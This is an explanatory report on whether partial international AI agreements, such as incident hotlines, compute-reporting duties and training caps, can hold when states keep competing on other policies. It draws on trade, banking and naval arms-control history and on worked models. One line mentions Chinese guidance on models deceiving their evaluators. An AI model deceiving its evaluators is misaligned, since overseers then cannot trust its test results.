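# Can Partial International AI Agreements Hold Without Wider Policy Coordination?

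## What is a partial AI agreement, and what would it mean for one to hold?

An international AI agreement is a set of terms that governments negotiate about how they, and the companies under their law, develop and use artificial intelligence. Several already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 and the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It also reports a common complaint that many of these efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Researchers who want more give three main reasons: AI-related harms cross borders, the supply chain for AI chips is global, and states that compete with each other may neglect safety.

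A partial agreement covers only some of the relevant policies, only some of the relevant states, or both. For example, two governments might agree to tell each other about very large training runs but continue to set their own rules for chip exports, subsidies and military use. It is unclear whether such a deal can last, and whether it would do much good if it did.

### Policies, states and duties

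*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) sets out how political scientists might compare agreements. It covers explicit arrangements that prescribe, forbid or authorise behaviour, and leaves out tacit bargains, such as two rivals each holding back in the hope that the other will too. Its five design dimensions are membership (who is in), scope (which issues the terms cover), centralisation of tasks, control of the institution and flexibility.

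AI proposals also differ a great deal in how much they ask, so the strength of the duty needs a scale of its own. Four grades cover most cases:

- Talk: officials meet, or sign a statement of shared concern.
- Notify: a government tells another about a specified kind of event after it happens.
- Report: a government or company discloses its activities routinely, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
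- Limit: the parties refrain from something they could otherwise do.

The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of the most advanced AI, counts as talk on this scale. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China, US can cooperate on tech rules despite rivalry*, it was the first international agreement that both China and the United States had signed since a 2018 deal on Arctic fishing. Some forms of cooperation, such as joint safety research, don't fit the scale well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

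Three instruments come up again and again in the debate, and they sit at quite different points.

| Instrument | Policies covered | States included | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Communication about dangerous events | Usually two | Notify |
| Compute-reporting duty | Disclosure of large training runs, chip stocks or data centres, with no bound on their size | One state and its companies, a pair of states, or a larger group | Report |
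| Training cap | The amount of computing in a training run | Ideally every state that could exceed the cap | Limit |

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains that even a hotline would first require both governments to have domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 had no start date or definition of the incidents it would cover, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026).

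A training cap is far more demanding. It limits the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run takes. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cap on computing alone is still partial in the policies it covers. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a cap, because developers would go on finding better data and algorithms. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on algorithms as well.

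These duties are separable, though proposals often bundle them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how developers use their computing power, but only two would cap chip production. A government could accept the registry and the reports but refuse every limit.

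### The developer states, and how they affect one another

A developer state is one whose companies or agencies can train AI models at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models. In late 2026 the United States and China clearly qualify. The size of the gap between them depends on how it is measured. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, cites Stanford University's AI Index for a 2.7 percent American lead in March 2026 on the Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. Both figures can be right, since months of technical progress may barely change which answer a user prefers. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's report that China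 is close enough to believe it can catch up, which probably matters more to a negotiator than either figure.

No third state is as clear a case, and whether one qualifies depends on how loosely one reads "near the frontier". Some states matter because of their place in the chip supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and two South Korean firms and one American firm produce the high-bandwidth memory. An agreement that tracks chips would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea even if none of them trains a frontier model. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, envisages a core agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. It also warns that coordination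 gets harder if AI development spreads to more places.

Developer states affect one another through at least five kinds of policy:

- Chip exports. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recounts. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department said that it would review licences for certain chips case by case. Each such decision changes how much computing power a Chinese company can buy.
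- Subsidies. Public money for chip plants, data centres or electricity lowers costs for a state's own developers and gives its rival a reason to spend too.
- Safety rules. A rule that delays a model's release costs domestic developers time that foreign ones do not lose. The two systems already differ. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, and that its framework on risks such as models deceiving their evaluators is only guidance. The American idea of placing independent evaluators inside laboratories is still a proposal.
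- Release of model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and modify it. Publication hands foreign developers a finished product for which they did not have to pay the training cost. The 2025 draft treaty concedes that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and tries only to prevent large modifications.
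- Military use. If a government expects AI to decide a future conflict, it has more to lose by falling behind and more reason to hide what it is doing.

An agreement on reporting could leave all five untouched. In October 2026, about a month after the summit that produced the incident channel, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

### What compute reporting would disclose

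"Compute" usually means the chips and computing work used to train and run AI models. Ansari gives three reasons regulators keep coming back to it. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny others access to advanced chips. And computing operations can be counted, while the quality of data or the cleverness of an algorithm is hard to quantify.

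A report could contain several kinds of information, some much more sensitive than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses declarations of where AI chips are, what each data centre's chips have been doing, and which facilities could support a large training run. Much of the underlying data already exists. Ansari notes that cloud companies record chip-hours, hardware and power draw for billing.

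How much a report would add depends on what outsiders can find out without it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its separate search for large data centres identified facilities holding only 15 percent of the chips. A duty to declare who owns the chips would therefore add fairly little information, while a duty to declare where they are would probably add much more.

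For training runs, the usual trigger is a threshold in FLOP. Developers can estimate the total before they start, with a standard rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and then only that part counts.) Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

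6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to pose systemic risk and imposes extra duties. It is below 10^26, the level that triggered reporting under a 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025. It is also 36 times the threshold for the ban in the 2025 draft treaty. According to the draft treaty's commentary, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the example would take 10,000 of these chips about six weeks, though it would take longer in practice because large clusters rarely run at full speed.

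A model with twice the parameters, trained on half the tokens, would have the same total, so a developer could report 3.6 × 10^25 without revealing its design. That makes the reporting duty easier to accept but the report less informative about what the model can do. The total also depends on what is counted. Scholefield and colleagues note disagreement over whether thresholds should include only the initial training or also later refinement and the computing used to answer users.

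### Four outcomes

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance can be a misleading way to judge an agreement, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it has picked easy pieces. They were replying to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues proposed looking at the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody observes that alternative directly, so they suggested estimating it from the position at signing or from the earlier trend.

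They illustrated the point with a model of two states that each start with a 100 percent tariff. If one cheats on a treaty, the other temporarily suspends cooperation. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side expects a violation to bring two periods of suspension. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of a permanent breakdown cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers are specific to tariffs and depend on the model's assumptions, but the logic applies reasonably well to AI agreements. Few governments would gain much by ignoring a hotline, while a government that secretly broke a training cap might gain a great deal.

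An agreement *holds* when the parties meet their duties and the duties matter. For compute reporting, the evidence would be complete, punctual reports that include runs or sites the recipient did not know about. Stronger evidence would be a decision that somebody changed because of a report. An agreement can also hold for only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause and finds that cooperation is sustainable only while each side still has time to answer a secret advance by the other.

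An agreement *stalls* when it exists but adds little, even if every party complies fully. Behaviour then follows the earlier trend, as it would if governments set a reporting threshold so high that no developer reached it. An unused hotline is harder to judge, because it may only mean that nothing has happened. An observer would learn more from a test call.

The depth standard can be too harsh on modest arrangements. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that without strong institutions, the test should be whether an arrangement measurably improves coordination over the status quo, even if it guarantees nothing. He is writing about AI companies, regulators and infrastructure operators rather than rival states, but the test is fair for states too, and under it a shallow agreement that improves what each side knows has not stalled.

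An agreement *backfires* when it raises the risk it was meant to reduce. Developers might split their work into runs just under the threshold, restricted projects might move to a state outside the agreement, or a government might learn from a report that it is behind and order its companies to speed up. Backfiring is the hardest outcome to establish because risk can rise after a signing for unrelated reasons, so one needs evidence of how the agreement caused the rise.

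An agreement *expands* when it gains a policy, a member or a stronger duty. Expansion usually shows up in a document, such as a protocol, an accession or an amendment. Framework conventions are designed to expand. The parties first accept general obligations, then fill in the details through later protocols, as they did under the UN climate convention. But new text can be as shallow as the old, so an agreement may expand and stall at the same time.

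Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. Some argue that narrow deals are the feasible first step, because governments can accept non-binding agreements and shared norms now and build treaties on them later. Others argue that narrow deals fail as long as wider policy stays competitive, because each state can use its other policies to recover whatever it gave up in the deal.

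## When does agreeing on one policy push states to compete on another?

Economists who study tariffs and taxes have long known that a government can shift effort from a covered policy, which an agreement restricts, to an uncovered one that serves the same end. They call this policy substitution, and it has also happened in arms control. The damage depends on how much effort shifts and how harmful that effort is under the uncovered policy. Economists have found cases of both serious and minor damage.

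### One fault among several

The general argument goes back to a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster on the "second best". Most economies have many faults that make them less efficient, such as monopolies, tariffs and pollution that nobody pays for. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if some of these faults must stay, removing another may help, harm or make no difference. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, concedes that Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had noticed the point earlier. Other economists kept rediscovering it in particular settings without seeing how general it was.

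One of the article's examples concerns a small country that produces only good X and imports goods Y and Z at fixed world prices. It charges the same tariff on both imports, so its people buy too much X and too little of Y and Z. Now suppose that the tariff on Z has to stay, and the government may change only the tariff on Y. The obvious advice is to abolish it. But the best tariff on Y depends on what people consume it with:

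- If people use Y together with X, cheaper Y would lead them to buy even more X, which they already overuse. The government should raise the tariff on Y above the tariff on Z.
- If Y can replace both X and Z, the government should cut the tariff part of the way.
- If people use Y together with Z, cheaper Y would also increase purchases of Z, which they underuse. The government should go past zero and subsidise Y.

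Lipsey still recommends reform, through piecemeal improvements in specific situations, based on theory, evidence and a large amount of judgement. In his view, nobody can calculate the ideal setting for any one policy, because nobody has a model that contains all the important faults of a real economy. He returned to the point in 2012. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) disputes a claim that governments can safely follow the textbook rules one at a time.

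Lipsey also accepts one exception, which is that if two parts of an economy don't affect each other at all, faults in one have no bearing on reforms in the other. He knew of few demonstrated cases, but some AI agreements may come close. A hotline for dangerous incidents hardly changes what a state can gain from more chips or better research, so it gives the state little reason to alter its spending on either. The exception doesn't cover a limit on training compute, which does change those gains.

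### A cap on compute, worked through

Consider a state that builds AI capability in two ways. It can spend on computing that it has to report, x, or on research that it doesn't report, y. Its capability is the sum, s = x + y. The state gains 12s − s² from capability, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and it pays x²/2 + y². Its net gain is therefore:

12s − s² − x²/2 − y²

The marginal value of capability to the state is 12 − 2s, where s is its total capability. The marginal cost is x for compute and 2y for research, where x and y are the amounts of each. The state's net gain is highest when the marginal value equals both marginal costs, at x = 3 and y = 1.5. Capability is then 4.5 and the net gain is 27.

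Now suppose an agreement caps x at 1. The state expands its research until 2y = 12 − 2(1 + y), which gives y = 2.5 and a capability of 3.5. The state has cut its compute by 2, but its capability has fallen by only 1. For any cap c below 3, the state picks y = 3 − c/2, so research makes up for half of the compute that the cap removes. Even a complete ban on x would leave capability at 3, two-thirds of its original level.

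The cap reduces the state's net gain from 27 to 23. Without the option of extra research, the net gain would have dropped to 21. Substituting research for compute weakens the agreement, but it also reduces the temptation to break it. When y is 2.5, a small amount of secret compute is worth 5 per unit and costs 1. If y had stayed at 1.5, the same compute would be worth 7 per unit. This result fits the warning from Downs and colleagues that good compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little.

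Whether the cap reduces harm depends on how dangerous the extra research is. Suppose each unit of x does one unit of harm to the rest of the world and each unit of y does w units. Total harm is 3 + 1.5w without the cap and 1 + 2.5w with it, so the cap makes things worse if w is greater than 2. A stricter cap would not help in that case, because each further cut in compute would add more harm through research than it removed.

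Nobody has measured w, and there are arguments in both directions. Unreported research may be more dangerous because rivals cannot prepare for what they don't know about, and a secret project may skip outside safety tests. It may be less dangerous if most of it goes into making existing systems cheaper to run.

### What a duty to report would change

A requirement only to report sets no limits. If reporting doesn't harm the state, it still picks x = 3 and y = 1.5, and only what others know changes. Effort shifts only when reporting harms the state, as it might by revealing that the state is behind, showing a rival where to spy, or leading to later demands for limits.

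Suppose these costs are r per unit of reported compute. The state then picks x = 3 − r/2 and y = 1.5 + r/4. At r = 1, research rises from 1.5 to 1.75, much less than under the cap. Total harm still rises if w is greater than 2, but only slightly.

A reporting threshold can cause a sharper response. Suppose the duty to report applies only when x is above 2 and brings a fixed cost. The state's net gain is 26 if it stays at 2, and 27 minus the cost if it reports. It will therefore stay at 2 to avoid reporting if the cost is greater than 1.

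Existing thresholds burden developers, partly by design. As Ansari explains, a developer whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Developers therefore have more reason to stay below the threshold than if it triggered only a declaration. They would likewise have more reason to avoid an international reporting duty if governments attached domestic safety rules to it.

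### What the example leaves out

The example has only one state. In a real agreement, the other side would accept the same cap, which could change how much each side wants capability. If a government mainly wants to avoid falling behind, a cap that slows both sides equally harms it less, so it has less reason to make up the loss through research. But a government that suspects its rival of doing secret research might do more of its own.

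The example also assumes that compute and research are simple alternatives. In practice AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips can make research less productive. One can represent this by adding a term kxy to the state's gain, where k measures how much each input helps the other. The best level of research under a cap is then:

y = (12 − (2 − k)x) / 4

A tighter cap still pushes the state towards research when k is below 2, but when k is above 2 it reduces research too, even though the agreement doesn't cover research. A shared cap would look considerably better if frontier research worked this second way. Whether it does probably depends on the type of research, since a new mathematical idea may need few chips until somebody tests it at scale.

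Finally, the state in the example knows exactly how much capability a unit of research will produce. Lipsey argues that innovators rarely know this and often cannot even assign probabilities to the outcomes, which is why equally well-informed companies pursuing the same breakthrough choose different lines of research. A government that loses access to compute may spend heavily on algorithms and gain little, or it may happen to find a method that makes the cap irrelevant.

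### Negotiators who expect substitution

Governments may anticipate this competition when they negotiate. Copeland (1990), in *Strategic Interaction among Nations*, modelled trade policy as a game in two stages. First, governments jointly make a binding commitment on one trade barrier. Then each government independently sets another barrier that can't be negotiated. Because governments foresee the second stage, they choose the negotiated barrier partly to influence what happens there. Copeland used this model to study the idea that trade agreements contain loopholes.

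The same reasoning applies to the capped-compute example. If w is 1, sensible negotiators would still want a cap, but they would expect only half the reduction in capability suggested by the agreement's text. If w is 3, they would leave compute uncapped, because every unit they removed would increase total harm by half a unit. Foresight therefore protects governments from the worst agreements if they have a reasonable estimate of w and want to reduce total harm, but it doesn't protect the public from an agreement that governments sign mainly to look active.

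### Common capital rules and lenient regulators

Regulators' treatment of companies can also shift in harmful ways. Acharya (2003), in *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?*, examined common rules on bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Many governments had agreed on minimum capital levels but not on closure policy, which is what a central bank does when a bank fails. A strict central bank shuts the failed bank, while a lenient one may let it keep operating, which economists call forbearance.

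Take two countries, one strict and one lenient. The argument runs as follows:

1. Owners in the lenient country have less to fear from failure, because they may keep their bank. This makes risky business more attractive to them.
2. The lenient country could compensate by demanding more capital from its banks. A common minimum that takes no account of closure policy fails to provide this correction.
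3. Banks from the two countries compete, so the effects of leniency spill over. Banks in the strict country lose some of their competitive advantage.
4. The strict country's central bank comes under pressure to become lenient too, if it cares about the owners of its own banks. Closure policies may then move towards the worst one.

In Acharya's model, a shared standard on one policy can do harm because the other policy should vary with it. Whether it does depends on how closely central banks align themselves with bank owners.

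Governments that agree on one AI policy could plausibly end up competing on another. Two governments might agree on the compute threshold above which companies must report a model, but decide separately what to do when a reported model fails a safety test. One orders its company to delay release, while the other lets its company release the model and fix the problem later. The delayed company loses customers and asks its government for the same treatment. How far the government gives way would depend on who decides. An independent safety regulator has less reason to yield than a ministry whose main task is to promote the national AI industry.

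Governments already treat safety rules as something they can give up to develop AI faster. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must weaken safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states, though it didn't become law. Supporters warned that without the moratorium, the United States would lose the race to China. A few months earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

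This shows that governments have another way to compete and are willing to use it. No agreement on compute was in force, however, so it doesn't show that one would make them use it more. Abiri also argues that weaker rules often fail to speed up innovation, since companies benefit from clear rules and certainty about liability. Much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation, so it may not carry over to AI. Even if he is right, a government that believes safety rules slow its companies down may loosen those rules after agreeing to limits on something else.

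### People outside the deal can react

Cooperation may also backfire because people who are not party to the deal change their behaviour. The standard example is Rogoff (1985), *Can International Monetary Cooperation be Counterproductive*. As Frankel (1988) summarises the result, coordination can reduce welfare if it makes it harder for a government to commit credibly to low inflation. Frankel adds that coordination is pointless if each government already has enough policies of its own to reach its goals whatever the others do.

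Carraro and Giavazzi (1988), in *Can International Policy Coordination Really Be Counterproductive?*, analyze a similar model. In each of two countries, a union sets wages and then the central bank sets the money supply. The banks dislike inflation but want employment above its normal level. If one bank expands the money supply alone, its currency weakens and imports become more expensive, which gives it a reason to hold back. If both banks expand together, the exchange rate does not change and that reason disappears. Unions expect the extra inflation and ask for higher wages in advance. Employment ends up at its normal level whether or not the banks cooperate, but prices are higher if they do.

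The size of the difference depends on how strongly money affects prices. Let k be the extra employment each bank wants and g the weight it gives to employment. Let a be the effect of a monetary expansion on prices at home, and e the additional effect through the exchange rate. Prices rise by gk/a if the banks cooperate and by gk/(a + e) if they don't. When a and e are equal, cooperation doubles the rise in prices without increasing employment.

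Carraro and Giavazzi nevertheless think that people draw the wrong lesson from Rogoff. Once the unions have fixed wages, each central bank does better by cooperating, whatever the wage is. The unions know this, so they will never believe a promise not to cooperate. The outcome without cooperation would be better, but the banks cannot reach it unless they find a way to bind themselves. If they could do that, they could commit directly to low inflation, which would be better still. Carraro and Giavazzi accept that cooperation can leave both banks worse off than if they were unable to cooperate, so the dispute is about which outcomes are available.

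They suggest that a stronger case against cooperation might come from models with more players, such as separate monetary and fiscal authorities in each country. The euro area has this structure, since its members share a currency but keep their own budgets. *International Policy Cooperation May Be Undesirable* (Kehoe, 1986) gives another counterexample to the belief that cooperation always helps.

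Companies are probably the outsiders who matter most for AI. If they expected governments to limit training runs in a year, they might buy chips early and start their largest runs before the limit took effect. Governments could reduce this problem by applying the limit from the day they announced the talks, but they would have to persuade companies that they meant it. A reporting duty gives companies less reason to rush, unless they expect it to lead to a limit.

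### Why one narrow promise can be enough

The trade economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger reached a more hopeful result in 2001, when they studied whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) needed to negotiate over labour and environmental standards as well as trade barriers. Critics feared that countries would weaken these standards to help their companies compete. Bagwell and Staiger concluded that governments could keep control of their standards without any loss of efficiency, as long as they honoured their promises on market access.

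In their model, two countries trade two goods, and each government sets a tariff and its own standards. A standard might be a minimum working age or a limit on factory emissions. The governments can have many aims, such as raising national income or protecting favoured industries. The model assumes that pollution doesn't cross borders and that governments don't care directly about conditions abroad. One government's choices can therefore affect the other country only through the prices at which they trade.

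Without an agreement, each government restricts imports too much because doing so lowers the price foreign exporters receive. Trade is therefore too low, but each government still chooses a sensible combination of tariffs and standards for that level of trade. It has no reason to accept a worse combination at home if the change doesn't affect the terms on which it trades.

An agreement on tariffs alone upsets this. The government still wants fewer imports but can no longer raise its tariff, so it weakens its labour or environmental standards to make local producers more competitive. This is the substitution that pessimists expect. Bagwell and Staiger propose that governments instead promise a level of market access, meaning the opportunity foreign exporters have to sell in the country. Each government then chooses its own combination of policies to provide that access.

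Suppose a country promises low tariffs and then relaxes its emissions rules. Its factories' costs fall and it imports less. Under WTO rules, the exporting country can complain that it has lost the market access it negotiated, even though the first country has broken no rule. The first country must then restore the access another way or let the exporter withdraw an equivalent concession. Bagwell and Staiger would also let a country that tightens its emissions rules, and imports more as a result, raise its tariff enough to return to the level of access it promised. With this change, governments would have no incentive to distort their standards in either direction.

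Governments have rarely used the procedure. Of more than 250 proceedings between 1947 and 1995 under the relevant article of the trade rules, only 14 centred on complaints of this kind, and none explicitly concerned labour or environmental standards. Such complaints are hard to win, although the possibility of one may still deter some governments. Bagwell and Staiger also leave enforcement out of their model, and they accept that governments should negotiate directly about harm that crosses borders other than through trade, as with global warming.

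Their result implies that AI negotiators should look for the equivalent of market access. Training compute is more like a tariff, because it is one of several policies that produce the effect other states worry about. In the worked example, that effect comes from capability. An agreement could limit capability to 3.5 and let the state choose how to stay within the limit. The state would then pick x = 2.33 and y = 1.17, the cheapest way to reach that level.

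| Agreement | Compute (x) | Research (y) | Capability | State's net gain | Harm if w = 1 | Harm if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 27 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Cap compute at 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 23 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Limit capability to 3.5 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 3.5 | 25.67 | 3.5 | 5.83 |

Both agreements reduce capability by the same amount, but the state loses only a third as much under the limit on capability. That limit also reduces harm for every value of w, because the state cuts compute and research in the same proportion. But somebody has to measure capability, and rivals might never agree on how to test each other's models.

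### Does compute carry most of the effect?

A useful test of a partial agreement is whether the policy it covers accounts for most of the effect that one state's choices have on another. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on what share of the effort removed by a cap shifts to other policies, and how harmful each unit is there relative to a unit of the capped policy. The cap reduces total harm only if the product of those two numbers is below 1. In the worked example the share is one half, so the cap increases total harm when w, the relative harm, is greater than 2.

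Long-run evidence suggests that very large differences in training compute are a fairly good indicator of differences in capability. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Models improved enormously over that period, and few people think they could have done so on the hardware of 13 years earlier.

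Smaller differences in compute are much less informative. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a reporting duty with the same threshold would not have covered it. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, but if frontier compute keeps doubling every six months, it will also grow tenfold in about 20 months.

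The closest thing to a real test of a compute cap is the American restrictions on chip sales to China, which limit only one side. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and Global Times gave a barely larger figure for March 2026. If performance depended almost entirely on chips, we would have expected the gap to widen.

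However, the restrictions never strictly capped China's compute. Ansari points out that they provide no means of detecting chips that reach China through third countries, or of stopping Chinese developers from renting computing power abroad or combining many weaker chips. Some of the catching up may therefore reflect compute that the controls failed to block. The comparison also can't show what would have happened without the restrictions, when Chinese models might have overtaken American ones. It is decent evidence that a state with less compute can stay close to the frontier, but poor evidence of how much of the catching up came from better methods.

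Four possible substitutes are worth separating, because an agreement could reach some of them more easily than others.

Algorithmic progress is the most serious problem for a limit on compute. A better training method gets more capability from the same number of operations, so counting FLOP does not detect it. Ansari lists algorithmic progress among the main threats to compute-based governance. It could overtake a limit over time, but even on the day of signing, two states that report the same compute could have quite different capabilities.

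Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the standard formula for training compute counts only the smaller model's own training. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens would come to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the limit of 10^24 in the 2025 draft treaty, even if its teacher model had used a hundred times as much. Ansari notes that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has established an independent technical way to check whether developers have avoided a threshold through distillation. But distillation needs a strong teacher, so if both developer states kept to the same cap, it would do more to spread existing capabilities than to create new ones. That makes it a bigger problem for an agreement meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading than for one meant to slow frontier development.

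Inference-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer a question, including any long chain of reasoning before the answer. Developers can often improve results by letting a model work for longer, and a limit on training runs doesn't count this extra compute. A model with 400 billion parameters needs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so generating 45 trillion tokens would use as much compute as a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference still needs chips, so a duty to report chip stocks and data centres would capture the capacity for it, unlike a duty to report training runs.

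Subsidies work differently, because they make the other substitutes cheaper. Suppose a company replaces the state in the worked example, with the same gains and costs, and the government pays half of its research costs. With compute capped at 1, the company raises y to 3.33 and its capability reaches 4.33, nearly the original 4.5. A subsidy of 57 percent would cancel the effect of the cap. A government could do this openly and still comply with the letter of the agreement. A later report on chip stocks would reflect subsidies for chips and data centres, but not subsidies for researchers.

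A cap on training runs alone is therefore probably too narrow, because too much competition can move into algorithms and inference, and governments can pay for the move. A limit on all large stocks of AI chips would do better, because training, inference and many research experiments use the same hardware. It would still not cover safety rules, military use, or algorithmic progress that needs few chips.

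A reporting duty can hold even if it does poorly on this test, because it gives states much less reason to shift effort than a cap does. But the reports may gradually cover less of what matters. One response, borrowed from the trade rules, would be to let a party reopen the agreement when another party's uncovered policies have removed most of the agreement's value, even if nobody has broken its terms. A large new subsidy for research outside the reporting duty might qualify. The parties would first have to agree on what they expected to learn from the reports. The equivalent step is easier in trade because exporters can see when their sales fall.

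## What happened when rivals limited only one class of weapon?

Military rivals have several times agreed to limit one kind of weapon while leaving close substitutes unrestricted. These agreements are a harder test of policy substitution than trade or banking rules, because the parties feared each other and no court had authority over them.

| Agreement | Limited | Left free | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
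| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers | Numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Until the end of 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Still in force |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads per missile, and bombers | Five-year term, to 1977 |
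| New START, 2011 | Deployed long-range warheads and their launchers | Stored and short-range warheads, and China's whole arsenal | Until February 2026 |

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, three navies planned to expand at once. The US Congress had approved the largest naval programme in its history, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The Washington treaty stopped most of this expansion. Its text, archived by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), commits the parties to abandon their programmes for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Replacement tonnage was capped at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan (according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, 2018), and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No replacement battleship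 could exceed 35,000 tons.

According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers but capped each one at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Any ship above those limits counted as a capital ship. Navies then designed cruisers close to the limits. The first American ones, begun in 1926, displaced 9,100 tons and carried ten eight-inch guns. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, argues that the treaty merely redirected competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and calls its ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction.

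An attempt to extend the limits failed at Geneva in 1927. The American proposal was about 250,000 tons of cruisers, which Naval Gazing (2019) points out was roughly what the US Navy already planned to buy. The London treaty of 1930 finally closed the gap. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the allowances:

| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
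| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

The parties also agreed not to lay down any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

According to Arms Control Wonk, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, a total of nearly 1.8 million tons. The heavy-cruiser allowances of 1930 add up to 435,200 tons. Even if the treaty caused all of that cruiser building, the three navies replaced only about a quarter of the tonnage they had given up. Including submarines and lighter ships would raise the share somewhat. But "fiction" is too strong a word for this outcome, because the replacement was only partial and heavy cruisers were less threatening than battleships, ton for ton.

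It is harder to establish what the navies would have built without a treaty. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* recounts that the US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, wanted American and British battle fleets of a million tons each. Legislatures might never have paid for that. A U.S. Navy history describes popular rejection of high defence spending on both sides of the Atlantic, and the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Japanese moderates feared the cost of a naval race. The treaty therefore probably saved less money than the abandoned tonnage implies. It probably also led to less cruiser building than its critics suggest, because the turn towards smaller ships had other causes. Submarines had done more damage in the war than battleships, and Britain had begun building cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons before the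 Washington conference.

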